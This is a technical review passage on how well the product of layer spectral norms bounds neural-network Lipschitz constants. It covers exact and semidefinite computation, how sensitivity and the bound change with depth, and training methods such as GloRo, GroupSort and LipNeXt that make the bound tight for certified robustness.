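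*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combined such ranges with the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. For a ball of inputs around one image, it bounds how far each unit's input can move from its value at the centre. If that value is 3 and the unit's sensitivity is at most 10, a ball of radius 0.1 keeps the unit's input between 2 and 4, so the gate stays open. With a radius of 1, the range would be −7 to 13, and the gate could be open or closed. As the ball shrinks, the resulting sensitivity bounds approach the exact Jacobian norm at its centre.

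The ranges become less informative as the region grows, because they widen from layer to layer and leave more gates undetermined. Kuang and colleagues therefore consider local and global bounds qualitatively different. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the local constant to high accuracy when the ball is small enough, but this does not help with the constant over all inputs.

A local bound can still prove that the product overstates a network's sensitivity near particular images. If the product is 1,000 and the local bound for a ball is 10, the product overstates the network's sensitivity within that ball by a factor of at least 100. Computing such a bound for a ball around every training image would give a proven upper limit on the effective constant at that radius, which could replace the sampled estimate. The global looseness factor would remain unknown, since the network could be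 much steeper elsewhere.

### Exact computation

Exact methods consider only gate patterns that some input can produce, so they remove all the slack. In the 1,000-unit network with equal biases, all gates open or close together, and an exact method finds a constant of 0. Jordan and Dimakis represent each undetermined gate as a binary variable and use a mixed-integer solver to find the largest norm of the generalized Jacobian. LipBaB (2021) splits the problem into cases where a particular gate is open or closed and calculates an upper bound for each. It discards cases that cannot contain the maximum and keeps splitting the rest until their bounds are exact.

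In the worst case, each additional undetermined gate doubles the work. Sixty such gates allow about 10¹⁸ patterns, though a solver can often eliminate most of them early. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) still describes exact computation as intractable for networks of practical size.

Jordan and Dimakis's results also can't be compared directly with a product of spectral norms, because their solver measures distance by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change, while spectral norms use Euclidean length. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the Euclidean length of a change can be up to 28 times the largest change to any single pixel.

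In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) describe the ReLU gates with polynomial constraints and solve a hierarchy of semidefinite programs to bound the global or local Lipschitz constant. Higher levels of the hierarchy can give tighter bounds but need more computation. In some of their tests, this approach gave better bounds in less time than a linear-programming method.

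### Where looseness is proved

For small examples such as the dead-unit network, direct calculation gives the exact looseness factor. For trained, fully connected networks with a few layers, semidefinite bounds prove that the product is too large, but the factor can be modest, such as 1.5 for the three-layer MNIST network. These bounds also prove looseness for random networks with up to 100 layers. Xu and Sivaranjani found that their bounds shrank relative to the product as depth increased.

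For AlexNet, GoogleNet and ResNet50, the evidence that the product is loose over all inputs is indirect. It comes from sampled lower bounds and, for AlexNet, a SeqLip estimate. Khromov and Singh computed ResNet50's Jacobian norm at training images, so the factor of 10⁴⁰ is certain only for very small changes to those images. It is an inference that the product overstates the Lipschitz constant over all inputs by a similar factor.

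ECLipsE-Fast could not prove such a factor even if it could handle the architecture. For a plain network with 49 hidden layers, it could prove a factor of at most 2⁴⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. Methods with separate multipliers for each unit don't have this limit, but their bounds can't go below the norm of the product of the weight matrices. If most of the slack in ResNet50 comes from gates that stay closed or cancellations that depend on the biases, proving that slack would require a method that determines which gate patterns can occur over the whole input space, which becomes intractable in large networks.

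## How the bound and the sensitivity change with depth

The product bound of a network with K layers is the geometric mean of its layer norms raised to the power K. The product can therefore become very large with depth even if the norms don't grow from layer to layer. Fifty layers with a mean norm of 1.1 give a product of about 117, and fifty with a mean norm of 2 give about 10¹⁵. With AlexNet's mean norm of about 5.5, fifty layers would give about 10³⁷. The product stays bounded as layers are added only if the mean norm is no more than 1 or only very slightly above it.

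The network's actual sensitivity need not grow with depth as the product does. This is clearest in random networks, because both can be calculated from theory.

### The product in a random network

He initialization, a common starting point for training ReLU networks, draws the weights of a layer with n inputs, n outputs and no biases independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. By a standard result of random matrix theory, the spectral norm of an n × n matrix with independent, mean-zero Gaussian entries of variance σ²/n approaches 2σ as n grows. Here σ = √2, so the norm approaches 2√2, or about 2.83. The product of the norms is then about 33,000 for ten such layers and about 4 × 10²² for fifty.

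For a fixed input x of length 1, each entry of Wx has variance 2/n, so the squares of its n entries add up to 2 on average. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which removes half of this sum on average, so the mean squared length returns to 1. The weights also double the mean squared length of a small change to the input, and the ReLU gates, each open with probability 1/2, remove half of it. After fifty layers, the mean squared stretch of a fixed direction is still 1.

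The factor of 2.83 per layer comes from the two main sources of slack in the product. The weight matrix stretches a typical direction by √2 but its top direction by 2√2, so assuming every layer stretches by the larger amount contributes a factor of 2. Treating all gates as open contributes the remaining factor of √2.

The Jacobian norm allows for the worst direction at a given input, so it is larger than the typical stretch, but it is still far below the product. At a fixed input, the gates can be treated as coin flips that are independent of the weights. Closed gates delete rows and columns, so each middle layer leaves a matrix of about n/2 × n/2 whose entries still have variance 2/n. For L such matrices, random matrix theory gives the squared norm of their product in the limit of large width as

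(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L,

which is roughly 2.7L when L is large. The norm is therefore about 5.3 for ten layers and 11.7 for fifty. (The first and last layers, which keep more rows or columns, can raise these figures by at most a factor of 2.) The worst-case stretch at a fixed input thus grows roughly as the square root of depth, while the product grows exponentially.

### The true constant of a random network

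The true constant could still be much larger if the network is far steeper at some inputs than at a typical one. For very wide networks, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that the difference is small. Their networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each and a single output. The hidden layers use weights of variance 2/N and no biases. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant is

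√(d · ln(eL)),

up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on d, L or N. Going from 10 to 50 hidden layers raises this expression by 22%. The product of the layer norms rises by a factor of about 10¹⁸.

The gradient at any nonzero input already has a length of order √d, so the largest gradient over all inputs is longer by only a factor of order √ln(eL), which is about 2.2 for fifty layers.

The theorem applies only if the width N is at least of order dL⁶ ln(eL). Even if the unstated constant in this condition were 1, a network with ten hidden layers and the 784 inputs of an MNIST image would need about 2.6 billion units per layer. For narrower networks, an earlier upper bound grows as C^L for some constant C. Dirksen and colleagues show that sensitivity does not grow exponentially with depth in very wide networks, but their zero-bias theorem does not establish whether it does at ordinary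 widths.

For networks whose biases come from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, the upper bound contains √L + √ln N in place of √ln(eL), so its growth with depth is still far from exponential. The lower bound stays the same, because a ReLU network with biases is always at least as steep as the same network without them. Far from the origin, the biases are negligible compared with the signal, and the network behaves as if it had none.

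Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied networks that are far deeper relative to their number of inputs. They proved that, with probability at least 0.9, a sufficiently deep random network is nearly constant on the unit sphere. For any two inputs x and y of length 1,

|f(x) − f(y)| / |f(x)| ≤ C √(log d / d),

where C is a universal constant. The output therefore has the same sign for every input, and no perturbation can flip it. The function isn't constant over the whole input space, since doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output.

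The reason is that each random layer makes different inputs more alike. If the angle between two inputs is θ, then after a wide random ReLU layer the cosine of the new angle is on average

sin θ / π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two perpendicular inputs come out of the first layer about 71 degrees apart. The angle falls to about 29 degrees after ten layers and 5 degrees after a hundred.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which small perturbations keep their mean squared length, because a straight path between the two inputs bends more and more as it passes through the layers, so its small steps partly cancel. With variance 2/n, two perpendicular inputs of length 1 start 1.41 apart and are about 0.51 apart after ten layers. For distant inputs, the ratio of output distance to input distance can therefore fall with depth even if Jacobian norms do not.

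This theorem requires the depth ℓ to be at least d³, where d is the number of inputs, and the width of each layer to lie between (ℓd)²⁰ and exp(√ℓ). With 100 inputs, that means at least a million layers of at least 10¹⁶⁰ units each. For random networks of fixed depth, by contrast, Bartlett and colleagues proved that a given input very probably has a small perturbation that flips the sign of the output. They leave open how sensitivity changes between these two regimes. In this model, though, the networks proved to have no adversarial examples are the very deep ones, whose products of spectral norms are extremely large.

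### Trained networks of different depths

Training changes the weights, so none of these theorems applies directly to a trained network. Scaman and Virmaux measured the effect of depth in two series of trained networks. Networks in the first series had two inputs and 20 units per hidden layer, and learned a smooth random function from 15,000 points. The second series were convolutional networks trained on MNIST. They measured sensitivity by grid search in the first series and by simulated annealing in the second. In the table, the mean norm is the geometric mean of the layer norms, and the ratio is the product of these norms divided by the measured sensitivity.

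| Network | Layers | Mean norm | Product | Measured sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 4 | 2.4 | 33.0 | 6.56 (grid) | 5 |
| Two inputs | 5 | 2.7 | 134 | 7.1 (grid) | 19 |
| Two inputs | 7 | 2.3 | 295 | 6.51 (grid) | 45 |
| Two inputs | 10 | 2.7 | 19,248 | 17.1 (grid) | 1,126 |
| MNIST | 4 | 3.6 | 174 | 25.5 (annealing) | 7 |
| MNIST | 5 | 3.8 | 790 | 22.2 (annealing) | 36 |
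| MNIST | 7 | 3.8 | 12,141 | 43.6 (annealing) | 278 |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.6 | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 107.8 (annealing) | 42,000 |

In the two-input series, the product rose almost 600-fold between four and ten layers, although the mean norm hardly changed. The grid estimate rose by a factor of only 2.6, and the seven-layer network was no steeper than the four-layer one. All four networks had learned the same function. A network that fits a function closely must roughly reproduce its slopes, so the true constants probably stayed similar.

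In the MNIST series, the mean norm rose from 3.6 to 4.6, but this explains only a small part of the increase in the product. Ten layers with the four-layer network's mean norm would give a product of about 400,000. The extra layers all had 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters.

Scaman and Virmaux warn that the annealing values for MNIST are probably too low. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found a slope of 5.77, while the grid search found 17.1 and checking the training points found 10.04. Annealing could also underestimate the constant more in deeper networks, which would exaggerate the trend. But the underestimation factor would have to be about 6,000 times larger for the ten-layer network than for the four-layer network for the ratio not to have grown between them.

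The refined bound, SeqLip, improved more on the product of spectral norms in deeper networks. For networks with two inputs, it was smaller than the product by a factor of 1.5 at four layers and 7.8 at ten. At ten layers, however, SeqLip was still 144 times the sensitivity estimated on a grid of inputs.

Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, using four random initializations for each depth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure against the logarithm of depth, starting from depth 2. The slopes imply the following changes each time the depth doubles.

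| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | × 1.2 | × 10 |
| Largest Jacobian norm on the data | × 0.17 | × 4.1 |
| Average Jacobian norm on the data | × 0.14 | × 2.3 |

Before training, deeper networks were less sensitive even though their products were slightly larger. The figures are close to those expected from the default initialization in the deep learning library PyTorch, which gives weights a variance of 1/(3n). A wide square layer then has a spectral norm of about 1.15 but multiplies the mean squared length of a perturbation by 1/6. Adding two layers therefore multiplies the typical stretch by 1/6, or about 0.17, and the product by about 1.3.

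After training, the deeper networks were more sensitive on the data. Depth can therefore affect sensitivity as well as the bound, although the product grew about 2.5 times as much as the largest Jacobian norm with each doubling of depth. The fits cover too few depths to distinguish a power law from exponential growth. They also can't be extrapolated to networks such as ResNet50, where the product exceeds the measured sensitivity by about 40 orders of magnitude.

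### The claim that depth amplifies perturbations exponentially

Some papers argue that actual perturbations, not just their upper bounds, grow exponentially with depth. *Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (Kenway, 2018) makes the strongest version of this claim, concluding that "the vulnerability to misclassification is directly due to the depth of a network".

Kenway's argument borrows from the renormalization group, a method physicists use to describe how a system looks at successively larger scales. The network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple probabilistic networks trained one layer at a time. A list of numbers g, called couplings, describes the probability distribution at each layer. Kenway assumes that with enough layers the couplings settle at a fixed point g\*, with a different fixed point for each output the network should give. Close to a fixed point, a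 small deviation changes from layer k to layer k + 1 according to

g⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − g\* = T (g⁽ᵏ⁾ − g\*),

where T is a matrix of derivatives. If T has an eigenvalue Λ greater than 1, a deviation along the corresponding eigenvector grows by a factor of Λ at every layer. With Λ = 1.1, a hundred layers would amplify it almost 14,000 times and could push the input towards the wrong output.

This argument avoids the slack that misaligned layers cause in the product bound. If the same matrix T acts at every layer, an eigenvector keeps its direction, so the growth along it actually occurs. But the layers of a trained network differ, and one layer may shrink a direction that the previous layer stretched. Kenway acknowledges that the layers may perform different transformations, but assumes that the sequence still converges.

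The conclusion that depth makes a network vulnerable also depends on an eigenvalue above 1, and Kenway does not show that any trained network has one. Kenway notes that a network can have several fixed points without such an eigenvalue, in which case only inputs that are ambiguous even to people would cause errors. Kenway proposes estimating T by sampling from the network's layers but reports no measurements.

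Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, combined a theorem with experiments. They moved an input along a curve, such as a circular arc between two images, and measured the length of the corresponding curve at each layer. For random ReLU networks with k units per layer and weights of variance σ²/k, they proved that the expected length after m layers is at least of order

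(σ√k / √(k + 1))^m

times the original length. They concluded that a perturbation at any layer grows exponentially with the number of layers after it.

The theorem doesn't determine how large σ must be for growth to begin, because its order-of-magnitude notation leaves a constant unspecified. A random ReLU layer multiplies the mean squared stretch by σ²/2, so the expected length cannot grow if σ² is 2 or less. Raghu and colleagues were surprised that their convolutional network showed no exponential growth when initialized with σ² = 2, but this agrees with the calculation.

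After training on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, the same network did lengthen the curve exponentially with depth, except at the pooling layers and the last dense layer. The weights had grown in every layer. In a network with batch normalization, the normalization layers shortened the curve. The experiment shows that hidden layers can stretch typical changes, not just worst-case ones, more and more with depth. However, larger weights also enlarge the activations, so a longer curve does not necessarily mean a larger change relative to the signal. If the margin grows at the same rate, changing the predicted class is no easier than before.

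Raghu and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a trained network. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points when added to the first layer and by about 2 points when added to the fifth. This supports their view that early errors do more damage, but the experiment changed the weights, not the inputs. They did not test adversarial perturbations and suggested tracking these through the layers as future work.

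### Measurements from layer to layer

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tracked adversarial perturbations through trained classifiers to build a detector for them. At each layer they calculated the squared distance between the activations for the original and the changed image, divided by the number of activations. A layer's amplification is this value after the layer divided by the value before it. They set a reference limit for each layer using ordinary image changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise).

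The comparison covered twelve pairings of a ResNet or VGG network with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. On average, 87.5% of adversarial perturbations exceeded the reference limit in at least one layer, compared with 3.6% of ordinary changes. This is direct evidence that adversarial perturbations can grow unusually fast inside a network.

Some of the difference may come from the size of the changes to the image rather than their direction. Crops and flips change an image much more than a typical adversarial perturbation, and Zou and colleagues found in AlexNet that the stretch along the steepest direction weakens as the change gets larger. Yun and colleagues also did not compare the amplification with the layers' spectral norms, so their results don't show that adversarial perturbations grow by nearly the maximum factor at each layer, which the 2013 explanation would require.

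For adversarial perturbations, the layer with the largest amplification accounted for 70% of the sum over all layers on average. Yun and colleagues take this as evidence that the growth happens in a few large jumps, but it is also compatible with steady growth across many layers, because amplifications multiply rather than add. If nine layers each have an amplification of 2 and a tenth has 40, the tenth accounts for 69% of the sum, yet the other nine together amplify the perturbation 512-fold. Dividing by the number of activations can also create an apparent jump where a layer has far fewer outputs than inputs.

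In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) studied how coarsely one can round a network's numbers before its accuracy collapses. Tarawneh left the network's input unchanged and instead added random noise to every weight matrix and to the activations entering each matrix multiplication or convolution, in proportion to their size. Amplification here is the relative change in the output per unit of relative noise.

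If each layer passes on relative noise without enlarging it, the squared magnitudes of independent noise from D layers add, so the total noise grows as √D. It grows because noise enters at more layers, not because the layers repeatedly stretch it. In plain fully connected networks with 32 units per layer, the measured amplification grew as depth to the power 0.55, close to the predicted 0.5. In standard convolutional networks and vision transformers, it stayed flat or fell slightly with depth.

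These results are hard to reconcile with exponential growth of typical relative perturbations. If each of 64 blocks amplified relative noise by just 10%, noise from the first block would be about 400 times larger on leaving the last. Tarawneh found almost no increase in amplification between 4 and 64 blocks in residual convolutional networks whose branches had a fixed scale of 1/√8. This doesn't contradict the curves of Raghu and colleagues, who measured absolute lengths. Absolute changes can grow exponentially while relative changes stay the same if the activations grow at the same rate.

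However, random noise spreads over all directions, so measuring its effect tells us little about the direction the network amplifies most. A network could suppress nearly all random noise and still strongly amplify a chosen perturbation. Tarawneh's measurements therefore constrain estimates of the typical stretch, not the Lipschitz constant.

The amplification of the language model GPT-2 fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer version to 3.4 in the 48-layer version. It also took about twice as much noise to halve the accuracy of the 48-layer version. However, that version's layers are about twice as wide, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

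## Training that makes the product bound tight

Most trained networks have loose product bounds partly because nothing in their training penalizes looseness. A different training objective, or layers that preserve the length of a signal, can bring the product within a factor of about two of the true Lipschitz constant or even make them equal. The main drawback is lower accuracy on difficult tasks.

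### Why ordinary training leaves the slack in place

The usual training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so weights that compute the same function have the same loss, however large the product of their layers' spectral norms. Weight decay favours smaller weights, but it penalizes the sum of all the squared singular values, not the product of each layer's largest one. Training can therefore leave the norms larger than necessary to compute the function.

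In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the product as typically "overly pessimistic" after ordinary training. They add that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not automatically give large certified radii, because ordinary training does not push the class boundaries away from the data.

### Layers that stretch all directions equally

Kuang and colleagues prove what tight weights look like in a very simple case, a network of square matrices with no activation functions that computes the identity:

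W_K W_{K−1} ⋯ W₁ = I.

The true constant is 1. They prove that the product of the layer norms equals 1 exactly when every layer has condition number 1. The condition number of an invertible matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, so a value of 1 means the matrix stretches all directions equally.

One direction has a short proof. If each layer i stretches every vector by the same factor cᵢ, then the layers together stretch every vector by c₁c₂⋯c_K, which is also the product of their spectral norms. This product must be 1 because the network computes the identity.

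For the other direction, a slight variant of their argument works. Pick any layer Wᵢ, and let A be the combined matrix of the layers before it and B that of the layers after it. Since BWᵢA = I, the inverse of Wᵢ is AB, whose norm is at most the product of the norms of all the other layers. Therefore

P ≥ ‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wᵢ⁻¹‖,

and the right-hand side is the condition number of Wᵢ. P can equal 1 only if every condition number is 1. A single layer with a condition number of 100 makes the product at least 100 times too large, whatever the other layers do. The matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) both have a condition number of 100, and their product bound is exactly 100.

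If we replace the 10 in these matrices with an adjustable number a ≥ 1 and the 0.1 with 1/a, the network computes the identity for every a. The ordinary loss doesn't depend on a, so its gradient with respect to a is zero. The product P of the spectral norms is a², so adding a penalty μP to the loss makes that gradient 2μa. Training then lowers a to 1, where the bound is exact.

Kuang and colleagues expect something similar in larger networks because these usually have more weights than they need, so some change in the weights should lower the product while barely changing the function. They conclude that the product "becomes tight when penalized", but prove this only for the linear case.

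With ReLU, a penalty can't always remove the slack. Suppose a network with one hidden layer computes |x|, with incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights aᵢ. When x is large and positive, only the units with positive wᵢ are on, so their products aᵢwᵢ must sum to 1. When x is large and negative, only the units with negative wᵢ are on, so their products must sum to −1. The absolute values |aᵢwᵢ| therefore sum to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the two layer norms is also at least 2. A penalty can reduce that product to 2 but not to the true constant of 1, however many units the layer has.

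### GloRo networks

Leino and colleagues put the product into the training objective by adding an extra class, which means "not certified". Suppose class j has the highest score, yⱼ, and ε is the radius to certify. The score of the extra class is the largest value, over all rivals i, of

yᵢ + εKᵢⱼ,

where Kᵢⱼ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of yⱼ − yᵢ, which they calculate from the layer norms. If yⱼ is still the highest score, no perturbation shorter than ε can change the prediction.

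For example, let the two highest scores be 5 and 3, with ε = 0.5. If K is 2, the extra class scores 4 and the network certifies its prediction. If K is 10, the extra class has the highest score, 8. The extra class is never the correct label, so its high score raises the ordinary classification loss, and training reduces that loss by widening the margin or shrinking the layer norms. Leino and colleagues call a network trained this way a GloRo network.

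They compared the product with the steepest slope that an optimizer could find anywhere in the input space. They also searched for the steepest slope within ε of each test image and averaged the slopes found over the images.

| Dataset | Upper bound (product) | Steepest slope found | Ratio | Average near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
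| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The true constant is at least as large as the steepest slope found, so these products overstate it by at most the ratios in the table.

With ordinary training, the products were around 10⁷ on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, while the average slopes near test images were 96 and 41. Leino and colleagues report that the lower bounds on the global constant could be orders of magnitude below the product. The new objective probably accounts for most of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the GloRo networks also used MinMax activations instead of the ReLU used in the ordinary networks.

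Leino and colleagues also proved that if local constants suffice to certify a finite set of points, then some other classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with its global constant, which holds over all inputs. This classifier's score grows in proportion to the distance from the class boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier. In the GloRo networks, the average slope near test images was between 6% and 35% of the product.

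### Activations and weights that preserve length

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) explains the difficulty with ReLU by following the gradient backwards from the output to the input. If every layer has a norm of at most 1, no step can lengthen the gradient, so a function with slope 1 almost everywhere needs every step to preserve the gradient's length. A closed ReLU gate sets an entry of the gradient to zero, which shortens the gradient unless that entry was already zero. The gates of all units that affect the output must therefore stay open, which makes the network linear.

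The theorem applies to networks whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activation functions act on each unit separately, never decrease and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. In experiments, the units of norm-constrained ReLU networks stayed active most of the time, so the networks lost much of their capacity to represent nonlinear functions.

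Anil and colleagues proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the length of every vector. MinMax, the version with groups of two, lets a network compute |x| with incoming weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 and the same outgoing weights. The activation receives x/√2 and −x/√2 and returns the larger value, |x|/√2, and the smaller one, −|x|/√2. The outgoing weights combine these into |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. Both weight vectors have norm 1, so the product of the layer norms is 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

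The weight matrices must preserve length too. Capping the largest singular value at 1 isn't enough, because the others can still shrink the gradient. Anil and colleagues therefore push all the singular values to 1 with Björck orthonormalization. In its simplest form, each round changes a singular value s to (3s − s³)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The update in Parseval networks is a much weaker version of the same step. Anil and colleagues also prove that if a network with layer norms of at most 1 computes a function with slope 1 almost everywhere, the same architecture can compute it with weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1.

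If all the layers are square, the Jacobian at every input is a product of orthogonal and permutation matrices, so all its singular values are 1. The product of the layer spectral norms then equals the network's sensitivity at every input, including photographs.

Layers that change the number of units can loosen the bound again. Luo and colleagues note that a matrix with more inputs than outputs must map some directions to zero, even if all its nonzero singular values are 1. Suppose one layer sends x to two units, each with weight 1/√2, and the next combines them with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but the output is always 0.

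*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari et al., 2023) warns that a layer with an enforced bound of 1 can have a smaller true constant, so a deep stack of such layers may shrink signals too much. If the true constant is 0.9 in each of 50 layers, the difference between two signals can keep at most about 0.5% of its length. The paper also points out that a loose bound regularizes a network more than necessary. If the bound is ten times the true constant, limiting the bound to 10 limits the true constant to 1.

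### A penalized product against semidefinite methods

Kuang and colleagues combined a penalty on the product of spectral norms with an activation designed to keep the product bound tight. Their quadrature activation maps each value t to the pair (cos t, sin t). The derivatives are −sin t and cos t, whose squares sum to 1, so the activation preserves the length of any small change in t, and no unit can stop responding to changes in its input.

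Pairing cos t with sin t also makes hidden biases unnecessary, because sin(t + b) is a weighted sum of the two. When two sine units cancel each other, their combined weights on cos t and sin t are zero, so the norm is also zero.

Kuang and colleagues add μP to the loss, where P is the product of the layer spectral norms. Every 200 steps, they multiply μ by P divided by the target bound, so μ rises when P is above the target and falls when P is below it.

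They tested this on MNIST with ten target bounds from 10 to 100. The competing methods included four ReLU architectures that use conditions from semidefinite programming to guarantee their bounds. The table gives the training loss for two of these, Sandwich and CPL (Convex Potential Layers), and for the penalized product with each activation.

| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | Penalty, ReLU | Penalty, quadrature |
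|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The quadrature network had the lowest loss at the seven targets from 21.5 upwards. CPL had the lowest loss at the three strictest targets, and at a target of 10, Sandwich and a third semidefinite method also had lower losses than the quadrature network. With ReLU, the penalized product's loss was about 11 times CPL's at a target of 10, but it was lower than that of all four semidefinite methods from 59.9 upwards. A penalty can therefore make the simple product competitive even without a special activation when the target is loose.

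The practical difference was small. Every method reached a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% at every target, and most of these losses are too close to zero for further reductions to matter much. The experiment also compares losses at a given bound, so it provides evidence that the penalized product is useful but does not measure how tight it is.

In a second test, networks compressed MNIST images to between 8 and 128 numbers and then reconstructed them. Each network had a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a norm that it learned. The baseline was principal component analysis, the best possible linear method. The quadrature network's reconstruction error on the training images was 12% to 24% lower than the baseline at every compressed size. The ReLU network with a penalized product never beat the baseline, and MinMax roughly matched it. MinMax preserves the gradient's length, so that property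 alone was not enough to improve on a linear method on this task.

### The cost in accuracy

Leino and colleagues compared GloRo networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. For CIFAR-10 they used a radius of 36/255, enough to change one colour value by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a level each. The ordinary network classified 85.7% of test images correctly but certified none, while the GloRo network classified 77.0% correctly and certified 58.4%. GloRo training lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet, where both networks scored below 36%, and by 0.2 points on MNIST with a radius of 0.3.

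Only part of the gap between 77.0% and 58.4% comes from the bound being loose. Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the product with the steepest slope found would raise the certified share to about 64%.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz-constrained networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to certifying robustness against Euclidean perturbations. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for constrained networks. Its architecture uses orthogonal weight matrices and replaces ReLU with an activation that takes the absolute value of some units and leaves the rest unchanged.

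LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. Because each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product stays at 1 as layers are added. On 400 ImageNet classes, going from 8 to 128 layers raised accuracy from 30.7% to 47.5%.

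| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% (108/255) |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% (108/255) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% (108/255) |
| ImageNet, model for radius 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Not given |
| ImageNet, model for radius 1 | 41.0% | Not given | 22.4% (1) |

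The best unconstrained classifiers exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with about 25 million parameters reaches roughly 76%, 19 points more than the constrained model with 2 billion parameters. Constrained models do keep improving as they get larger. The previous best Lipschitz-constrained model in Hu and colleagues' ImageNet comparison reached 52.3% accuracy, with 40.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

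A bound of 1 doesn't lower accuracy by itself. Dividing the last layer of any network by the product of its layer norms gives a bound of 1 and leaves every prediction and certified radius unchanged. *LiST* (2026) uses the same kind of rescaling in training. Dividing the scores by a number τ before computing the loss is equivalent to multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant by 1/τ. Accuracy falls when training requires margins that are large relative to the bound. Both ImageNet models in the table have a bound of 1, but the one for the larger radius is 16 points less accurate.

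### Small bounds in transformers

A network can have a much smaller product without losing accuracy when the target is easier. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small dense networks on CIFAR-10 that both reached about 45% accuracy. One had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square lengths, but their ratio of about 500 would be the same with Euclidean lengths because the conversion multiplies both by the same factor. The network with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy under attack. This doesn't show that the larger product made the other network vulnerable, because the two were also trained with different optimizers.

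The trade-off between a small bound and accuracy was much harsher for the language model. The ordinary model predicted 39.4% of next tokens correctly. With every weight norm capped at 1, the overall bound was 10 and accuracy fell to 21.2%. Models with a cap of 8 reached accuracies of up to 36.5%, but their bounds were at least 10¹⁰⁵. The version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy needed a cap of 16 and four times as much training text, and its bound was 10²⁶⁴.

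The caps limit each matrix separately, and the training objective does not penalize the overall bound. The residual connections keep the bound from growing with depth only if each block has a constant of at most 1, which a cap of 16 does not ensure. The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is therefore the bound this method needed, and a language model with the same accuracy might have a far smaller true constant.

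## What the bound says about adversarial vulnerability

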